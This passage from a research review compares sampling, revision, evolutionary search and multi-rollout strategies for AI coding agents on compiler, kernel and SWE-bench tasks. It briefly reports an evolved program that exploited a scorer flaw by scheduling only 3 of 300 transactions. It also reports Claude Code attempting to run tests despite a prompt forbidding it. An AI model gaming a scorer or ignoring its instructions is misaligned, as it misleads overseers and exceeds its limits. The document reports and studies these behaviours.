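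With one greedy answer, the model's programs were 2.87% smaller than those from the compiler's own setting for small code. An autotuner, which searches through many pass lists by trial and error, reduced size by about 5%. The researchers then trained the model to use feedback. It predicted the instruction count along with its pass list, and the feedback reported whether the list was valid and the prediction correct. A second attempt with this feedback increased the model's size reduction to 3.4%.

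Sampling gained far more. Ten samples from the original model reached about 86% of the autotuner's improvement, compared with 57% for the greedy answer. With 100 samples at temperature 1.4, the figure was 98%. With equal numbers of calls, up to five, sampling at temperature 1 started lowest but led from the second call on. The revision loop did about as well as sampling at temperature 0.4.

### What could explain the difference

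No experiment has varied the differences between these two tasks one at a time, but some probably matter more than others.

The most likely explanation is a difference in what the feedback contains. When a kernel doesn't compile, the error message points to the cause, and a timing profile shows which operation to work on next. The compiler feedback, by contrast, mostly concerned the model's predictions. A wrong prediction suggests that a better pass list may exist, but it doesn't show which passes to change.

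A high temperature also probably does less damage in the compiler task than in the kernel task, because a pass list is short and an unusual choice will often still give a working program. A kernel is a long program in a language that models have seen little of, and one unlikely token can stop it from compiling.

The models also differ. The compiler model was small, and its training included feedback only on greedy answers, so it had no practice with the more varied programs that sampling produces. DeepSeek-R1 was much stronger. But the kind of task doesn't determine whether fresh sampling or revision works better either, since ten fresh samples from DeepSeek-V3 solved 14 Level 2 tasks and its best revision run solved 7.

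### Longer runs, more runs and teams

Current agents can work on a kernel for hours, timing each version, so one run is already a long revision loop. Wang and colleagues compared ways of using more computation on such runs across 12 tasks, including three GPU kernels, a mathematical formalization and a structural design problem. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, and agents worked for 12 hours on each task except one.

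Longer runs helped little on the one task where the researchers checked, which was to build a model that classifies the nodes of a graph. Agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two independent six-hour runs, which together also take twelve hours, averaged 57.6. The six-hour scores come from the first half of the twelve-hour runs, so agents given only six hours might have paced themselves differently.

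They then put agents in teams of ten. Each agent works separately but can post notes and code to a common forum, and nobody assigns the work. The system runs several teams in parallel and keeps the best result. Averaged over the 12 tasks, teams scored 10% higher than the same number of independent agents when the budget was 10 agents, and 27% higher when it was 100.

One task, mathematical formalization, accounts for much of that average. Agents fill in missing proofs, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8, compared with 19.0 for the best of 100 agents. The average gains over the other 11 tasks are about 3% with 10 agents and 12% with 100. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, independent agents did slightly better than teams on the formalization task. Teams led at every budget on only three of the eight tasks repeated with that model.

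### The best of N as a formula

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. If the scores of independent runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N runs = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Runs (N) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
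| a(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

The first ten runs add about one and a half standard deviations to the expected score, and the next 90 add only one more. For large N, a(N) is close to √(2 ln N), but for ten runs that approximation gives 2.15, which is much too high.

With 100 agents, you can make 100 single runs or run ten teams of ten. If both have the same σ, the teams have a higher expected best score when their mean is higher by more than (2.51 − 1.54)σ, or 0.97σ. The required lead is 1.30σ with 20 agents and 0.73σ with 1,000, so using ten agents per attempt becomes easier to justify as the total number of agents grows.

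An attempt that costs ten times as much needs a mean score one standard deviation higher to break even. This nearly agrees with the rule for pass/fail tasks, which requires ten times the chance of success. A score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean turns up in 0.6% of runs. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the same score turns up in 6.7% of runs, about 11 times as often.

On the graph task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 for the best of 100. They reached 81.5. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the formula predicts 92.1 for the best of ten. They reached 95.1. The formula works less well when the scores are far from normally distributed.

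| Task | One agent: mean (standard deviation) | One team of ten | Predicted gain from teams, 100 agents | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | 52.1 (11.8) | 79.0 (8.5) | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Mathematical formalization | 3.5 (4.5) | 23.2 (15.7) | 222.7% | 187.7% |
| Kernel for an attention layer | 7.3 (3.3) | 13.1 (1.6) | 0.8% | 39.8% |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 (17.9) | 74.3 (1.8) | −28.0% | 0.7% |

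In the advertisement task, some agents' very low scores increased the standard deviation, so the formula greatly overestimated the best of 100. On the attention kernel, single agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling of 12, which the formula does not account for. Both predictions are off because the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole distribution, while the best of N depends on its upper end. The formula correctly predicted the winning method on 9 of the 12 tasks.

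It also explains why a single huge team is a poor choice. The system gets only one score from it, however much that score could vary between runs. In tests on four tasks, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30%. Agents also copy each other's best solutions, which helps a small team but can make a large one settle on a single approach.

### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary program search also passes discoveries from one attempt to another, through a database of programs instead of a forum. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described Google DeepMind's version, which repeats four steps:

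1. The system picks a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the task description.
3. A language model writes an edit to the parent.
4. The system runs and scores the new program and adds it to the database.

AlphaEvolve revises a population of programs. Like REx, it can return to any earlier program, whereas an ordinary revision loop works on its latest one. To preserve variety, its database borrows from methods that keep separate subpopulations and from methods that keep the best program of each of several kinds.

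AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a GPU kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%.

Novikov and colleagues measured what the population added by running a version that always edited the initial program. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse on both mathematical problems they tried, which were finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and packing spheres around a central one.

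### Evolution against plain sampling

Later comparisons on a wider range of problems are less favorable to evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four problems. A simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors and ignores their scores, did so on six. Cost limited ShinkaEvolve to one run per problem, so luck may have affected some of the results.

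How the researchers set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote that problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods improved the bound to 0.3482.

Many comparisons count proposals, meaning candidate programs. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, gave every method 64 proposals. Evolution improved throughout, while plain sampling gained little after the first samples.

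But a proposal in evolutionary search uses many more tokens than a fresh sample, because its prompt contains the parent program and others from the database. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal and 4,000 to 6,000 per sample, so a proposal used nearly six times as many on average. They compared three evolutionary systems with plain sampling, giving each the same number of tokens. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best from sampling, with the range over the three systems.

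| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |

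The Heilbronn problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Plain sampling fell furthest behind on this problem in the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good solution to it keeps bringing improvements for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh sample is nearly as good as an edit. However, the benefit of evolution doesn't depend on the task alone. On data transfers, evolution had a large lead with Gemini 2.5 Flash but almost none with GPT-5 mini.

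A small gain can also be worth more than the ratios suggest. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve set a record by improving the score 0.07%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358, so a lead of 4% is large. The comparison favors sampling in two other ways. It stopped when the fresh samples ran out, while evolution was still improving faster. And much of a proposal's extra token use is input, which is cheaper than output, so evolution would probably do better in a comparison by price.

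Even the ranking of the evolutionary systems depends on the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers ran each system from 40 independent starts of 200 steps. On the data-transfer task, EvoX ranked last of three systems with one start and first with 40. The best split of a fixed budget between starts and steps also varied by system. On the request-scheduling task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 starts of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 starts of 22 steps.

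### Always editing the best program

Keeping a population of programs may not be necessary. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that draws 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. The paper compares this with repeated edits of the original program, using the same number of model calls. The method did best on circle packing and on a problem about overlapping functions, but no method had a clear lead on a third problem, about sets of integers. The experiments used only three runs per method and one open model per problem.

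On the overlap problem, they also tried keeping several top programs, adding diverse ones, dividing the search into subpopulations and showing the model the program's output, but none of these helped. The result for program output need not contradict KernelBench, because a program that already runs has no crash for the output to explain.

Always choosing the highest-scoring program worked poorly in the experiments by Sharony and colleagues, where the score was the share of tests passed. It may work better in optimisation tasks because a running time or packing score measures the goal itself, and because each round samples many edits to the same program, which gives some of the variety that a chain of single revisions lacks.

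Much of the search in evolutionary systems also appears to be wasted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined logs from 121 runs of 100 steps each. Most steps went to branches that contributed nothing to the final best program, which was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted in an earlier edit.

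### When the best score is wrong

Selecting the highest-scoring program can mean selecting one that exploits a flaw in the scorer. In experiments by Oved and colleagues, one system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five at scheduling database transactions. But its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer didn't check for the rest. When the researchers required complete schedules, the factor fell to 1.02. Running more starts increases this risk, because one exploit among thousands of programs is enough to get the top score.

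Noise causes a similar error. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for agent designs that solve contest mathematics problems, which measured each design's accuracy on three runs. When they remeasured the winning designs on ten runs, the scores fell, because the searches had partly selected lucky measurements. All the searches did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote over several answers.

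A correct and precise score can still fail to carry over to new inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for ten optimization contests on the organizers' private tests. In one contest, OpenEvolve's search raised its private-test rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's search lowered its rating by 1,610 even though its public score rose.

For the matrix multiplication kernel, Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only how the work was split up, not the arithmetic, so no proposal could make the result wrong. They also measured the kernel's speed on matrix shapes not used in the search. For the attention kernel, they compared every proposal with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

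## Coding agents on whole repositories

Work on a whole repository often starts with only a bug report, a large codebase and a test suite that passes despite the bug, so the agent has no score for ranking its attempts as it would in an optimisation task. It has to find the right files, edit them and decide what to test. Most of the results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A patch is correct if it passes the hidden tests that failed before the fix and doesn't break any that already passed.

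A coding agent revises its work within one rollout. It edits a file, runs some tests, reads the output and edits again, with its earlier steps still in its context. Repeated sampling means running several rollouts from the original code, each in its own copy of the environment, and submitting one of the resulting patches. A system that does this always combines the two strategies, since every rollout includes revisions. CodeMonkeys, a system from Stanford, sets the number of rollouts separately from the limit on revisions. Its agent refines a test script for up to eight iterations and then a patch for up to eight more, and the system collects ten candidates per issue.

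Rollouts can also repeat themselves, much as a model does when it is anchored to a failed program. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, measured this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. They counted two actions as similar if the model used the same subnetworks for both. The least repetitive fifth of rollouts solved 33.8% of their issues, and the most repetitive fifth solved 5.4%. Hard issues probably cause both repetition and failure, so repetition itself explains only part of the gap.

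### What it costs to run code

Testing a short function takes only a Python interpreter and a few seconds, but testing a repository requires the right language version and every dependency. A team therefore has to maintain a container (a self-contained copy of the environment) for each project and release. Training one agent in *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took about 13,000 container images.

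Test logs and stack traces lengthen the conversation that the agent resends with every call, and a full test suite can take from several minutes to hours. Several rollouts can share the environment setup, but each needs its own context and test runs.

### Agents that may not run the tests

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues measured what agents gain from running tests. They first analyzed 7,745 public rollouts from the SWE-bench leaderboard, covering four agent systems and twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, with averages ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one system to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another. About 58% of the test runs passed, and late runs passed more often than early ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, one system's pass rate rose from 42% in the first third of a rollout to 72% in the last. The agents may have corrected their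 mistakes, or they may have chosen easier tests toward the end.

The controlled experiment used 200 tasks, the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified. Three agents attempted each task under five rules about running code, for 3,000 rollouts in total. Under the strictest rule, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left the project's dependencies uninstalled. The agent could still search and read the code. Two other rules limited it to one or three test runs. The fourth let it run as many tests as it liked but reminded it that each run had a cost, and the fifth set no limit.

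| Agent and benchmark | Solved, no test runs | Solved, budget of one test run | Solved, no limit | Tokens, no test runs | Tokens, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5), Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% | 69,000 | 158,000 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5), Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% | 63,000 | 167,000 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% | 409,000 | 473,000 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% | 539,000 | 544,000 |
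| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B), Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% | 196,000 | 266,000 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B), Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% | 109,000 | 337,000 |

When barred from running tests, the two commercial agents solved 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks on average (five out of 400), which is not a significant difference. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Codex's token savings were much smaller, at 14% on Lite and 1% on Verified.

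By the break-even rule, a Claude Code rollout without test runs had more than twice the chance of success per token. Two of them used fewer tokens than one rollout with no limit. The experiment didn't test whether two such rollouts would do better than one. A system would also have to choose between their patches, which is harder without running anything.

Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts returned a usable pass or fail. The researchers therefore repeated its Verified runs with the test commands blocked in the tool itself. Claude Code then solved 63% of tasks, compared with 67% with no limit, and saved about as many tokens as before.

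OpenCode did best when told to run only one test. It submitted a non-empty patch on 74 of the 100 Lite tasks with that instruction, but on only 50 with no limit. Lin and colleagues think that without a limit, test output crowded its context of 65,000 tokens. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, because OpenCode started more test runs per Lite task when told to run one (12.9) than with no limit (10.7), and it used more tokens too. The instruction may have helped in some other way, such as by getting the model to edit sooner.

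### Why the test runs changed so little

In 363 of 400 cases, the commercial agents either solved the task both with running code banned and with no limit on it, or failed it both times. Of the other 37 tasks, they solved 21 only when they could run code and 16 only when they couldn't. In 54 to 66% of cases, the agents made a single edit and never changed it, whether or not they could run code.

In 65 of the 80 cases (81%) where Claude Code tested its own patch but still failed the task, at least one of its test runs had passed. The same was true of Codex in all 52 such cases. As with CodeT, the agent's own tests may share its misreading of the task, and a pass can then lead it to stop with a wrong patch.

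These percentages are imprecise. A case counts if any test run passed at any point, even if it checked something trivial, so the figures don't show that the final patch passed every test the agent tried. The paper describes the cases as tasks that failed under both rules, but its other counts give 58 such tasks for Claude Code and 48 for Codex, fewer than the totals used here.

OpenCode failed earlier. It tested its patch in only about half of its failed cases, and at least one test run passed in only 11% of those. A weak agent's tests may pass too rarely for false reassurance to matter.

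### What old, public bugs can show

In the experiment, Claude Code and Codex could solve most of the SWE-bench tasks within their reach without running code. The result is weaker evidence that running code doesn't help them. The 21 rescued and 16 lost tasks give a rough 95% interval of −2 to +4 points for the average benefit of running code, and a gain of three or four points would justify running it in some settings. In a formal test of whether the two rules were equivalent to within five points, only one of the six combinations of agent and benchmark passed.

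Memorization is another concern, because the issues and their fixes were public before the models were trained. An agent that has memorized a fix doesn't need a test to find it. Lin and colleagues compared the patches that each agent wrote with and without test runs. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so the agents weren't mainly reproducing memorized patches. But an agent could have memorized the idea of a fix, or which file it was in, and still write the code differently each time.

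OpenCode was meant as a check, since its model's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But Verified is a subset of the original SWE-bench, so the model may still have seen the fixes. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that there was little room for test runs to make a difference.

Most of the fixes are short. Of the 100 reference fixes for the Verified tasks, 62 change one continuous block of code and only 13 change four or more. On those 13 tasks, Claude Code solved six without test runs and three with no limit on them, while Codex did equally well either way. Thirteen tasks are too few to show whether larger fixes need more testing. The experiment also didn't cover slow programs, whose running time an agent has to measure, or large new features.

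### Longer rollouts and more rollouts

A system that lets its agents run code can use extra budget for longer rollouts or for more of them. Song and colleagues tried both with SWE-Master, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained to fix repository issues. When they raised the limit from 25 to 150 turns, with the context capped at 128,000 tokens, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved rose to 61.4%, but it barely increased beyond about 125 turns.

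Part of the reason may be that agents keep working after they have fixed the issue. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of SWE-Master's rollouts ran out of budget without submitting a patch. Song and colleagues tested the code these rollouts left behind and found that 24.3% had already fixed the issue. The agent had kept writing and rewriting tests, some stricter than the task required. The researchers changed the system to submit the existing code when the budget ran out, for half the usual reward.

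One system ran eight rollouts per issue and used a second model to choose among the patches. The second model read each patch and the test cases, then predicted the test report without running anything. It made three predictions per patch, or 24 per issue, and the system submitted the patch with the highest average. This solved 70.8% of issues, while perfect selection would have solved 76.2%, so the selector captured nearly two-thirds of the available gain. If the test cases were the benchmark's hidden ones, a real system wouldn't have them and would probably choose less well.

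At the upper end of their range, extra turns added almost nothing, while extra rollouts added 9.4 points. But eight rollouts cost about eight times as much as one.

### Dropping unpromising rollouts early

Most of that money goes to rollouts the system throws away. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried to avoid some of the waste by scoring unfinished rollouts. Their method works in rounds:

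1. The agent continues the current rollouts for a fixed number of turns, with several continuations in parallel.
2. A judge model writes a list of criteria for this task and this stage, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or checked its edit. It draws on written lessons from other tasks.
3. The judge scores every unfinished rollout on the same criteria. The system drops any that now scores lower than the rollout it grew from.
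4. The best few go on to the next round. At the end the agent finishes only the top one.

The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified. Tokens are per task and include the judge's.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra: solved | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 58.6% | 3.15 million | 64.5% | 0.64 million |
| Eight full rollouts, best earlier selector | 63.4% | 25.95 million | 69.4% | 5.38 million |
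| Early scoring, cutoff of 20 turns | 64.8% | 3.96 million | 68.6% | 1.89 million |
| Early scoring, cutoff of 60 turns | 67.6% | 9.14 million | 71.4% | 5.01 million |
| Eight full rollouts, perfect choice | 76.2% | 25.19 million | 78.6% | 5.11 million |

On Nemotron 3 Ultra, early scoring with the 20-turn cutoff used a quarter more tokens than a single rollout and raised the solve rate by 6.2 points. It also beat choosing among eight complete rollouts, with about 15% as many tokens. On Qwen, the best setting saved only 7%. Qwen's rollouts use a fifth as many tokens, so the judge probably accounts for a larger share of the total.

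The evaluation favors the method in two ways. The lessons came from other SWE-bench Verified tasks, which the researchers had scored with the real hidden tests. They excluded lessons from the task being solved, but the benchmark draws on 12 projects, so other tasks may involve the same code. The token counts also leave out the tokens used to produce the lessons. None of the competing selectors ran tests, so the results don't show how early scoring compares with choosing by running tests.

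Choosing a correct patch from several samples also remains difficult. Chen and colleagues took four rollouts from each of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and picked the patch that agreed most with the others in its use of subnetworks. This solved 48.2% of issues, compared with 44.9% for a random choice, and comparing the patches' text did as well.

### Harder repositories

Fewer results are available on newer benchmarks. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks that require changes to several files. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks that require new features in 91 repositories and five programming languages. Its reference solutions add 668 lines on average. Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, gives agents up to eight hours.

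More rollouts still help on tasks of this kind. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that running several agents in parallel and having the model verify their work raised the larger model's score from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE and from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The gains are similar in percentage points, but the system solved 40% more tasks than a single agent on DeepSWE and 15% more on Terminal-Bench. A single agent fails about three in four DeepSWE tasks, which leaves more for other attempts to recover. The reported gains combine the effects of parallel runs and verification, and the extra agents multiply the compute each run uses.

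### Giving new rollouts a summary of old ones

Parallel rollouts repeat much of the same work, since every agent has to find its way around the codebase. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, passed on what earlier rollouts had learned, in four steps:

1. The agent makes 16 independent rollouts, and the model writes a short summary of each, with its main ideas, progress and mistakes.
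2. The model compares the summaries in pairs, voting eight times on each pair, until four remain.
3. The agent makes 16 new rollouts from the original code, with the four summaries in the prompt.
4. A second tournament picks the rollout to submit.

The new rollouts are revisions in the sense that they see earlier attempts, but they don't start from a failed patch. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

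| Model | Verified: first round, average | Verified: second round, average | Verified: final choice | Terminal-Bench 2.0: first round, average | Terminal-Bench 2.0: second round, average | Terminal-Bench 2.0: final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 47.0% | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 52.5% | 56.9% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 74.0% | 75.6% | 40.6% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
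| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 74.3% | 76.0% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 31.3% | 35.3% | 38.6% |

The second round improved the average rollout for every model, but much of the final gain would have come without it. A tournament among Sonnet 4.5's first 16 rollouts reached 73.6% on Verified and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench. The second round raised each score by two points, or ten tasks on Verified and two on Terminal-Bench.

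The second round also added fairly few steps, because agents that had read the summaries took far fewer per rollout. On Verified, Opus 4.5 went from 41 steps per rollout to 14, so its second round added about a third to the number of steps. For Sonnet 4.5, the second round added about half. Kim and colleagues didn't compare this with using the same number of steps for more first-round rollouts.

New rollouts improved more when they saw several earlier summaries instead of one. On 100 Verified tasks, Sonnet 4.5's first-round rollouts succeeded 69.9% of the time. The rate rose to 70.9% when each new rollout saw one earlier summary, 75.1% with four chosen at random, and 78.1% with the four tournament winners. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same pattern. Looking back at one attempt did almost nothing, similar to the results for revising a single program. Seeing several attempts lets the agent compare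 where they agree and where they differ.

Sharing summaries made the rollouts agree more, both in success and in failure. On the 326 Verified tasks where all four of Opus 4.5's chosen summaries came from successful rollouts, the new rollouts succeeded 99.2% of the time. On the 81 tasks where all four came from failures, they succeeded 0.1% of the time. Those tasks were harder to begin with, so the summaries were not the only cause. But the number of tasks on which no rollout succeeded rose in the second round, so some tasks that fresh rollouts had occasionally solved were never solved once the agent had read about the failures. The number of tasks that all 16 rollouts solved rose from 209 to 350. A system that keeps the first-round patches as candidates would lose fewer of the tasks that only fresh rollouts solved.

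Agents can also share what they learn while they are still working. Wang and colleagues used teams of agents that do this, and their 27-billion-parameter model beat a frontier model on half of their tasks at equal dollar cost.

### Going back to the step that went wrong

An agent's failed rollout may contain thirty good steps and one bad decision. A fresh rollout discards the good steps, and a summary keeps only a description of them. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests restarting from the step suspected of causing the failure.

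The researchers ran three systems, in which several agents divided up each task, on 200 web tasks instead of repository tasks. They kept the 536 runs that failed. They recorded every response from the model and its tools so that they could return to a chosen step by replaying the recording up to that point, then continue the run live.

A judge checked each step for signs of trouble, such as breaking a task constraint, repeating actions without progress, ignoring an error, or acting against the plan. When it found one, the system returned to that step and added an instruction specific to the problem. For example, it asked an agent that kept repeating itself to take an action that made progress.

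| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the suspicious step, with a matching instruction | 1 | 20.15% |
| Rerun from the start | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with comments from a critic | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Return to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

One targeted return repaired 2.9 times as many runs as up to three reruns. Jha found the opposite on short functions, where fresh solutions fixed 40 failed programs that targeted edits didn't, and edits fixed only three that fresh solutions didn't.

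The two experiments use "targeted" differently. Jha kept the code on both sides of the edited lines, while Luan and colleagues kept only what came before the bad step, and the agents redid everything after it. Unlike Jha's models, the agents also received an instruction about the mistake. Luan and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the value of that instruction from the value of finding the right step, but returning to a random step worked badly, so replaying part of a run isn't enough.

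Looking back at a failed attempt did worse than starting over, as it had with small models on short functions. But the plain reruns fixed failures partly by luck. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In one of the repaired cases, the agents answered "30%" from general knowledge because the web pages lacked the data, and the answer happened to be right.

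There are good reasons not to apply the 20.15% to coding agents. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at temperature zero, which may have made the reruns less varied and therefore weaker. The count of attempts excludes the judge's work at every step. The comparison includes only runs that had failed, so it doesn't show how often the judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

The closest test on repositories is *SWE-Replay* (2026), which either starts a new rollout or branches from an intermediate step of a stored one. It picks steps by how much unexplored code they could lead to, without using a model to judge them. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut costs by up to 17.4% and raised the share of issues solved by up to 3.8%, compared with running more rollouts. Even these best-case gains are much smaller than those Luan and colleagues saw. Branching avoids rerunning the early steps,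 but the agent still has to work out for itself what went wrong.
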